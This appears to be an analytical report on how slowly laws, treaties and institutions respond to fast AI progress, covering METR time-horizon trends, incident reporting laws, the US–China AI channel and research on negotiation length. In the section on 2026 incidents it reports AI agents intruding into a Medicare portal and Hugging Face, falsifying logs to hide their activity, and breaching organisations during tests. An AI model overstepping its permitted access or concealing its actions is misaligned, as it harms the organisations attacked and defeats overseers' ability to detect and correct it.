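# Institutional and negotiation time lags in the governance of rapid AI progress

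## What a governance lag is and how it compares with the speed of AI

AI governance is the laws, treaties, standards and public institutions that societies use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of these take years to produce, while frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date) changes noticeably within months. The governance lag is the time between a development that calls for a public response and when that response works in practice. A signed treaty without inspectors does not yet work in practice, and neither does a law whose duties do not yet apply.

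### The stages of a response and the critical path

A response passes through roughly seven stages. Those able to act must first learn of the problem and accept that it is one, which takes a period called the recognition lag. Governments must then open talks, negotiate a text and bring it into legal force. For a treaty, that usually means waiting until enough states ratify it, or formally consent to be bound by what they signed. Somebody must build an institution to run the agreement and staff it with trained people. Finally, the parties need a means of verification, so they can check that the others keep their word. A national law avoids some of these steps because no foreign state has to ratify it, but it still needs an agency and people who understand what they are overseeing.

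If every stage had to wait for the one before it, the total lag would be the sum of the stages. Some stages do have to wait. Nobody can ratify a text that negotiators have not agreed, and an inspector cannot demand entry to a data centre before a law grants the right. Other stages wait mostly out of habit. Engineers can work on verification before there is a treaty to verify, and a university can train inspectors before anyone knows who will employ them. The longest chain of stages that must follow one another, which project planners call the critical path, sets the shortest possible total time.

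An example with invented round numbers shows how this works.

| Stage | Months needed | Can begin when | Ends in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 12 | the warning sign appears | 12 |
| Opening of talks | 6 | recognition is complete | 18 |
| Negotiation | 24 | talks open | 42 |
| Entry into force | 18 | negotiators agree a text | 60 |
| Institution-building | 12 | negotiators agree a text | 54 |
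| Staffing | 18 | the institution exists | 72 |
| Verification methods | 36 | talks open | 54 |

These stages would take 126 months one after another, but because they overlap, they take 72. The critical path is negotiation, institution-building and staffing, so cutting ratification from 18 months to 6 would bring the treaty into force a year earlier without shortening the total. The inspectors would still be in training until month 72. Starting their training as soon as there is a text would save a year. Ratification and staffing would then both end in month 60, so any further saving would require shortening both. If the engineers wait for an agreed text before starting on verification, their work becomes part of the critical path and the whole process takes 78 months.

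### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Lawyers called the mismatch between the speed of technology and the speed of law "the pacing problem" well before large language models existed. The term appears in the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* contrasts technology, which can change exponentially, with legal, social and economic systems, which change incrementally. When growth is exponential, a legislative lag of fixed length always covers the same multiple of change, but each lag covers more change in absolute terms than the one before.

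David Collingridge described a different problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, control would be easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are clear, control is expensive and slow. This dilemma comes from a lack of knowledge, while the pacing problem comes from slow procedure, so solving one would leave the other. Frontier AI poses both problems, and they make each other worse, because waiting for better evidence uses up the months needed to make rules.

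The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymaker's version of this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The report says that progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, which does not settle when to act. The history of the series gives an idea of how long it takes just to assemble agreed evidence. World leaders gave the mandate at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the first edition appeared in January 2025, and the second followed in February 2026.

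Collingridge advised worrying less about predicting harms and more about keeping decisions flexible or reversible. Just Security objects that this risks acting only after the harm is done. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers, but the objection has force once other people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that define it), because nobody can then recall the model.

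### Would more capable AI shorten the lag?

One might hope that AI capable enough to cause the problem could also solve it by drafting the treaties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) responds to a sceptic with a similar view, who holds that the only urgent task is to make sure that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, does what people want. The sceptic reasons that no other preparation will have mattered if this fails, and that superintelligence can deal with the rest if it succeeds.

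MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this, since they see limited value in searching by hand today for drugs that AI may soon find much faster. But new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily speed that up dramatically. Training people is also slow, and if humans stay in control, they will make hugely important decisions with whatever background knowledge they have had time to acquire. Terms of office and chief executives' tenures also last years, so the people in charge at the decisive moment may have taken their positions long before it. Work of this kind therefore has to begin years before the challenge it addresses.

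The argument rests on what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people do not. If every process in history ran ten times faster, the same events would simply happen sooner. Speeding up only technology has the same effect as slowing people down. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 with all its technological change, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official schedules can be as hard to speed up as people are. The US Food and Drug Administration's meeting to consider emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

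The vaccine example is weaker than it looks, because the notice period was a month rather than several years, and people could shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to help with bargaining, with AI brokers finding possible deals and other technology making commitments easier to enforce. How much AI can shorten a particular lag therefore depends on what causes it. Good software will reduce the time officials spend drafting, translating and comparing texts, but it will do much less to change an election date, win a vote in a hostile legislature or overcome a rival's distrust. If treaties are slow mainly because of the paperwork, there is little reason to accept the time-lag argument. The argument is a good deal stronger if the delay comes from the need for consent.

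### How fast the frontier moves

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time and finds where it crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

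*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the metric and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend on a larger set of 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of around 12 hours.

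That last estimate was at the limit of what the method could measure. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a system can do and some it cannot in order to bound its ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to establish an upper bound. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At one doubling every four months, that range spans more than fourteen months of progress. The long tasks are also the least well calibrated, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

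METR responded with a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than METR's own January table.

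Other measurements roughly agree on how fast time horizons are growing, but much less on how long they are. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a similar study using a different benchmark, estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. It puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at nearly 38 hours, three times METR's central estimate.

METR's steepest trend, a doubling every 89 days, may be steep partly because of where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems, whereas beyond 30 minutes difficulty climbs steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a factor of ten. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so the 89-day trend includes some of these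 easier doublings. A crude check is to start the trend later. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes less than a year later, which makes three doublings at a little under four months each. This rests on only two data points, but it is close to the other estimates of 3.6 and 4.8 months.

It is disputed whether any of this carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and a program can score them. When METR gave models the messier task of designing new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate on the company's real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on that work would be a few hours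 at most, compared with a working week on METR's benchmark. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark charts mislead about both the level and the growth of real ability. He points out that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

He is right about the level, but the evidence on growth is more mixed. By October, OpenAI's agents had a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could manage at those success rates therefore more than doubled in seven months.

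There are signs that progress is speeding up further inside the companies. In a study published on 5 November, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders can hardly check this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. The models behind the latest gains were also unreleased, whereas METR's regular chart covers public ones, so a government that relies on public measurements learns of an advance later than the developer does. Even people close to the data misjudge the pace. Cotra, who works at METR,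 predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

### What a lag amounts to in doublings

The length of a lag and the doubling time together give a simple measure of how far the frontier moves while a response is under way. A lag of L months with a doubling time of d months spans L/d doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). For a lag of 48 months the competing estimates give these results:

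| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 48 months | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, since 2019 | 6.9 | 116 |
| 4.8 months | *WeirdML Time Horizons* | 10 | 1,024 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | METR, since 2023 | 11.2 | about 2,300 |
| 4 months | trend before the November update, per Newsroom America | 12 | 4,096 |
| 3.6 months | The Information, per Faisal | 13.3 | about 10,300 |
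| 2.9 months (89 days) | METR, since 2024 | 16.5 | about 92,000 |

The growth factor is extremely sensitive to the doubling time. It rises almost eight-hundredfold from the top row to the bottom row, while the number of doublings rises from 7 to 16, so the number of doublings is the safer figure to reason with. At a four-month doubling time, every four months cut from the lag reduces the number of doublings by one. At that rate, about three doublings took place in the thirteen months between the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*.

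These factors measure how out of date the evidence behind a rule will be, on one benchmark, by the time the rule works. They do not measure danger. A factor of 116 would turn a horizon of one 40-hour week into a little over two working years. A factor of 4,096 would turn it into about 80 working years, and it is hard to say what such a task would be or how anyone would time a person doing it. Fithian's result means that equal multiples are not equal steps in difficulty even within the range that METR has tested. Danger also depends on particular abilities, who has access to them and the safeguards around them. The horizon for software tasks could double twice without making a model any more useful to someone building a biological weapon, or a single release could make a model more useful for that purpose.

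A few months can decide whether a rule works. Suppose a rule can take hold only if it is working before frontier systems have gone through six more doublings, perhaps because by then too many parties will have the ability in question. That leaves about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling, and about 29 at 4.8. A response that needs 25 months is more than three months late on the first estimate and almost four months early on the second, and the measurements are not precise enough to show which estimate is right. A period like this, when a shift of a few months decides whether a rule will bind and nobody can yet tell whether it will, is an indeterminate phase. A three-month delay would not change the outcome for a response that needed ten months, which is early enough on both estimates, or sixty, which is too late on both.

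## From a warning sign to the opening of talks

Much of a governance lag can pass before any diplomat is involved. After something goes wrong, the developer of the AI system has to notice, somebody has to tell a government, and its officials have to accept that the event points to a real risk. These steps make up the recognition lag. Before talks can open, leaders must also give a mandate, and the officials who receive it must find a counterpart abroad with the authority to answer them. The events of 2026 allow rough estimates of how long most of these steps take.

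### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, entered non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about two-thirds of a doubling in 84 days.

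The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, came to light much sooner. OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by the American state broadcaster VOA.

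Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April.

| Incident | Began | First known disclosure | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 5 |
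| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April | 30 July, by Anthropic | 91 to 120 |

Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself, which explains the five-day lag. In the other two cases the news came from the developer, after about three months. Three incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference makes sense, because a well-monitored victim can see a break-in as it happens, whereas a developer may have to find one bad run among many ordinary ones. Agents that falsify logs make the search harder. The table probably understates detection times, because it can only include incidents that somebody eventually found.

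### Reporting deadlines start too late to help much

In the Medicare case, the Australian government learned of the intrusion after 84 days. OpenAI had learned of it at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and the government found out 10 to 40 days later. Legislators in Europe and the United States have set deadlines only for the second period.

| Law | Deadline | Clock starts when | Report goes to |
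|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | the developer learns that its model was involved | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | the developer discovers the incident | the state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour case |
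| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | 72 hours | the developer determines that an incident has occurred | the state |

The EU's figures come from the code, which companies sign voluntarily. The Act itself only requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

A 72-hour deadline would have brought the Australian notification forward by between 7 and 37 days. California's 15-day deadline might have made no difference if OpenAI learned of the intrusion in the last days of August. Probably none of these duties would have applied, however. California's covers a short list of critical incidents, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and viewing unpublished health statistics is unlikely to qualify. The EU's covers only serious incidents. A report to Brussels or to an office in California would also reach Canberra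 only if somebody passed it on.

Faster detection would have saved more time than a stricter reporting deadline, because detection accounted for the longer part of the delay. A duty to check the logs of test runs within, say, two weeks would have addressed that part. Such a duty is harder to write than a deadline, because a regulator can easily establish when a company sent a report but has to know a good deal about the company's systems to judge whether it checked them carefully enough.

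### When officials accept the risk

Officials who know of an incident can still disagree about what it means, and this is where the evidence dilemma arises. A simple inequality shows when it makes sense to act early, on weak evidence. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, D the harm that an early rule would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the rule if it is not. Acting now beats never acting when

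pD > (1 − p)C.

If D is twenty times C, then p only has to exceed 1/21, about 5%. With these invented numbers, officials should act on evidence most of them would call weak.

Governments can also wait. Another year of evidence may move p closer to 0 or 1, which makes a mistake less likely, but D shrinks in the meantime because a later rule prevents less harm. The governance lag makes this worse. If a response takes three years, the evidence that triggers it has to arrive three years before the harm. A government that insists on proof that appears only six months beforehand will be two and a half years late.

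Measures with a low C partly avoid this problem, especially if they also produce evidence. A duty to report incidents, for example, imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and the reports help show whether the danger is real.

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that AI agents will sometimes go beyond the limits of a test, but much weaker evidence that a future system could permanently escape human control. An official can therefore accept every fact about the Hugging Face attack and still see no case for a treaty.

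Oliver Guest, a researcher who in 2023 studied a possible agreement between the United States and China to regulate dangerous training runs, coined the term "risk awareness moment". After this moment, some audience is so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme countermeasures become possible, though not inevitable. The audience might be policy elites in one country, the general public or the staff of AI companies, and each can reach this point at a different time or never. Guest preferred the term to the more familiar "warning shot" because it does not specify what causes the concern, which could build up gradually without any single disaster.

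Guest thought his agreement would need such a moment among policy elites, and probably among the public, in at least one of the two countries. One country might be enough, because a worried government can offer the other something in return for joining. A visible accident would probably alarm people in both anyway. Even if both countries had such moments and advocates pushed hard, he put the chance of serious negotiations at only about 40%, with a signature roughly four years after those moments. He got the 40% by multiplying two guesses, 60% and 70%, and had found no good historical record of how often proposed agreements come about, so the figure is best read as one informed person's view that awareness often fails to lead to talks.

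The US administration does not seem to have reached this point by autumn 2026. When Trump agreed to an AI alert system with China in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

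The US and Chinese governments agreed to talk anyway. This fits Guest's argument that a measure doesn't need a risk awareness moment if it serves a purpose governments already care about. Neither government needs to believe in runaway superintelligence to want a warning before it mistakes the other's malfunctioning AI agent for an attack.

### The United States–China channel, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written between the Beijing and Washington summits of 2026,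 calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran it, rather than institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. That may be right, but a new president might equally have dropped a well-staffed channel because he associated it with his predecessor, and one case is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

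The next mandate came from the summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026, two years after Geneva. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years. Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but in June Washington had still not issued a parallel statement.

The incidents of the summer cannot have prompted this dialogue, because nobody had yet disclosed them, but they may have given it a specific task. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and the US side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the outcome, which the White House announced late on 25 September. The two countries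 would set up a channel for incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange by November.

This was 71 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which is very fast for an agreement between rival powers. It was possible partly because the leaders had already agreed to a dialogue in May and had scheduled a second summit. Otherwise, somebody would first have had to arrange a meeting.

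In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent set out what the United States expected from the dialogue. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text released by the Treasury, the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. There would also be a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes notes that China, in its public summary, promised a discussion of risks and benefits but did not list those areas of work. The two governments also used different names for the forum, which the Chinese foreign ministry called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

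Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

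As Bessent describes it, the principle goes well beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese wording is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Because one side describes the principle as a rule for military decisions and the other as a general aim, they will need to negotiate further before anyone can check compliance.

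As of 21 November, it was unclear whether officials had also held the separate exchange on AI due that month. Neither government had announced a date for it by 17 November.

Trade talks moved faster. The Board of Trade, which the two countries set up after the same Beijing summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its work included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip export controls.

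### What the governments left undefined

The White House fact sheet does not define an incident. By mid-November, the governments had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or how a country should respond to an alert. These gaps could make the channel both useless and dangerous. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

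The choice of threshold determines which incidents count, and the experts VOA interviewed disagree on where it will fall. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face attack would meet that definition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that puts a hospital out of action. By that standard, the Hugging Face attack probably would not count, and the Medicare intrusion certainly would not.

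The choice of threshold repeats the evidence dilemma on a smaller scale. A low threshold would give both governments early evidence of how agents misbehave, but it would also produce many false alarms and expose their companies' weaknesses to a rival. A high threshold would leave the line unused until people had been hurt.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The two call for different messages, because a government can warn its rival about an accident but is unlikely to announce an attack that it ordered. When an incident involves nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, she thinks communication should quickly reach both leaders.

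The governments also have to decide what an alert contains. A useful warning would describe how the agent got in, and that description could help the recipient get in the same way. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals little.

Triolo also points out that each government needs a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents before the two can agree on when to notify each other. They would probably need dedicated technical staff too. A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received, so in the Medicare case a hotline to Canberra would not have shortened the time before OpenAI itself noticed. Under the California and New York laws, companies report to state authorities, but the Treasury set up the channel with China, so somebody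 would have to connect the state authorities to the Treasury.

### Why neither government had one owner for the subject

Talks need officials who understand the technology and can commit their government. Asia Society argues that in both countries these tend to be different people, and calls this the expertise-authority gap. No agency in Washington combines the five functions that Asia Society says a government needs to bring together: evaluating models, reviewing them for national security, weighing the effects on industry, coordinating diplomacy and getting political approval.

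The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most expertise in testing frontier models. But it works through voluntary agreements with AI companies and cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations.

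The agencies with more power have narrower responsibilities. The Office of the National Cyber Director sought the leading role, but it focuses on network defence. The National Security Agency has technical skill and influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for opening talks with China. The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The State Department's arms control bureau would be well suited to handle part of the subject.

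An executive order of 2 June 2026 introduced a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, so that officials can run classified tests of the models' cyber abilities. The scheme leaves out most non-cyber risks.

Bessent came to lead the AI dialogue largely because it grew out of trade negotiations he was already leading. His role gave the dialogue a senior sponsor close to the president, which the Geneva talks had lacked. But the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle with all the agencies that want to take part.

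China has a similar problem. The Cyberspace Administration approves generative AI services for release and polices online content, while other ministries handle industrial standards, research, planning and cybercrime. The foreign ministry represents the country in international talks on AI, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the rest. Asia Society attributes this partly to Xi's deliberate policy of balancing the portfolios of senior leaders instead of putting all of AI under one of them. Vice Premier He Lifeng oversees the trade negotiations with the United States, while another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees the national science and technology agenda.

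CAISI has no direct Chinese counterpart either. The nearest body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutes. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not.

The leaders announced a channel in September despite fragmentation. Asia Society claims that fragmentation prevents such an announcement from turning into a working process. The missing details in November are consistent with that, but also with simple rivalry. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. If he is right, appointing one powerful AI official in each capital would not have produced much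 more.

Even with better organisation, Asia Society expected the dialogue to take at least one to two years to produce a layered arrangement of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. The arrangement would start with risks that both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and would fall well short of a treaty. One to two years is another three to six doublings at the four-month rate.

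## How long treaty negotiations take, and why

An alert channel can start with an understanding between two leaders, but a limit on how companies train AI models would need a text that both governments accept line by line. Past negotiations give a rough idea of how long that takes. They also give some evidence on whether treaties are slow because of paperwork or because of the need for consent.

### How long past negotiations took

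Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, used news reports to measure how long governments took to negotiate 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. On average, 28 months passed between the announcement that talks would begin and the announcement of a deal. That is enough time for seven doublings of METR's time horizon at four months each. Formal signature often followed several weeks or months later, partly because lawyers needed time to turn the political agreement into a contract.

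Multilateral agreements in general take somewhat longer. Simonelli assembled data on the negotiation of 168 of them in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011). Guest, who used her dataset in his forecast of a US–China agreement, gives a mean of 2.9 years from first written proposal to signature for multilateral agreements since 1945. The mean was 3.2 years for security agreements that a great power proposed.

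Simonelli also found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security agreements lasted longer, while talks on other subjects were shorter. Security talks may take longer because great powers resent an outside body setting the agenda for their weapons. But governments may also leave the hardest security problems to international organisations, in which case the difficulty of the problems would explain the delay.

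All these averages probably understate how long a new negotiation will take, because they leave out talks that never produced an agreement. Moser and Rose included only signed agreements, so their 28-month average excludes the Doha Round of global trade talks, which began in November 2001 and had already lasted more than ten years when they wrote.

### Why more parties take longer

Moser and Rose used a standard statistical model, the Cox proportional hazards model, to find out which talks finish sooner. It estimates the hazard, which here means the chance that talks still under way will reach a deal in the next short interval:

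h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline that all negotiations share, each x is a feature of the talks, and each β measures how much that feature matters. β was −0.64 for the logarithm of the number of parties, so doubling the number of parties multiplies the hazard by 2^(−0.64), or about 0.64, and talks among twenty countries have less than a quarter of the hazard of talks between two. The hazard was half as high when the parties came from different regions. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner.

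Rounds of global trade talks also got longer as more countries joined, though less neatly than Moser and Rose suggest. The first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. But the Dillon Round took 22 months with only 26 participants, even though 38 had completed the Torquay Round of 1950–51 in seven months. Something besides the number of participants must have slowed the Dillon Round, perhaps a harder agenda.

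Extra parties do the most harm when each can block the result. Miettinen and Vanberg (2020), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, show why with a theoretical model in which n parties divide a gain of fixed size. At the start of each round, every party can commit to rejecting anything below a certain share, much as a government might promise its parliament never to accept less. Each commitment holds with probability ρ and otherwise lapses for that round. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division, which under a unanimity rule passes only if all the others accept it.

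If everyone made modest demands, they could settle at once. But a party that expects somebody else's commitment to lapse can gain by demanding more, because the proposer can meet the demand out of what that other party loses. Modest demands are therefore stable only if

ρ^(n−2) ≥ 1/2.

When ρ is 0.9, some delay is unavoidable with nine or more parties, even if each party expects the others to be reasonable.

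The delay can rise steeply with the number of parties. If each commitment holds with a probability of only 0.4, each party tries to take everything above the minimum that the others would accept, and they reach a deal only in a round when at most one of the parties responding to the proposal is still bound by its commitment. On average, three parties need 1.2 rounds, five need 2.1 and ten need 14. Ten parties that met once a year, as the parties to the UN climate convention do, would need about 14 years.

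Holding sessions more often shortens each round. Miettinen and Vanberg find that it can also make modest demands stable, because fewer commitments lapse between sessions and parties therefore gain less by waiting for another party's to lapse. This added stability depends on their assumption that parties can renew their commitments before every session, however soon it comes.

Under any majority rule, even one that requires all but one party to agree, the delay disappears from the model. Parties then compete to join the winning coalition, and one that asks for too much gets left out. Arms control diplomats have avoided a veto this way, with mixed results. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, recounts how India and Pakistan refused to support the comprehensive nuclear test ban at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. Supporters took the text to the UN General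 Assembly, where no single state has a veto, and the Assembly adopted it in September 1996. The treaty has never come into force because some of the particular states whose consent it requires have not given it. A vote to adopt a treaty does not bind governments that stay out, and an AI treaty that bound only one of the United States and China would fail at its main purpose.

The negotiators and other specialists Bennett interviewed said that until the 1990s, a state with an objection usually looked for allies before using its veto. Since then, single states have blocked proposals at the Conference on Disarmament much more readily, often to extract concessions on unrelated matters, and the Conference has been deadlocked for about thirty years.

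With only two parties, the condition for modest demands always holds, so the model gives no reason to expect delay between the United States and China. But this result assumes that whoever makes the proposal drops its own commitment. If both governments stick to their commitments, they could still deadlock. Even so, keeping the number of parties low should help. Guest thought the easiest route would probably be an informal agreement between the United States and its allies, followed by a treaty between that group and China. He expected China to refuse a deal that left out allies capable of building advanced AI. This route is quick only if the allies can act as one party. If they can't, Guest thought a purely bilateral treaty might be easier.

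### Distant positions and divided governments

Talks between two parties tend to take longer when their opening positions are further apart. Lechner and Wüthrich (2018) found this in *Seal the Deal*, a study of 198 negotiations over preferential trade agreements, some of which took only months or even days. More ambitious agreements also took longer, but only among democracies. Lechner and Wüthrich had predicted this because leaders of autocracies have weaker links to domestic politics. A US–China agreement would pair a democracy with an autocracy, so their result doesn't show whether a more ambitious agreement would take longer.

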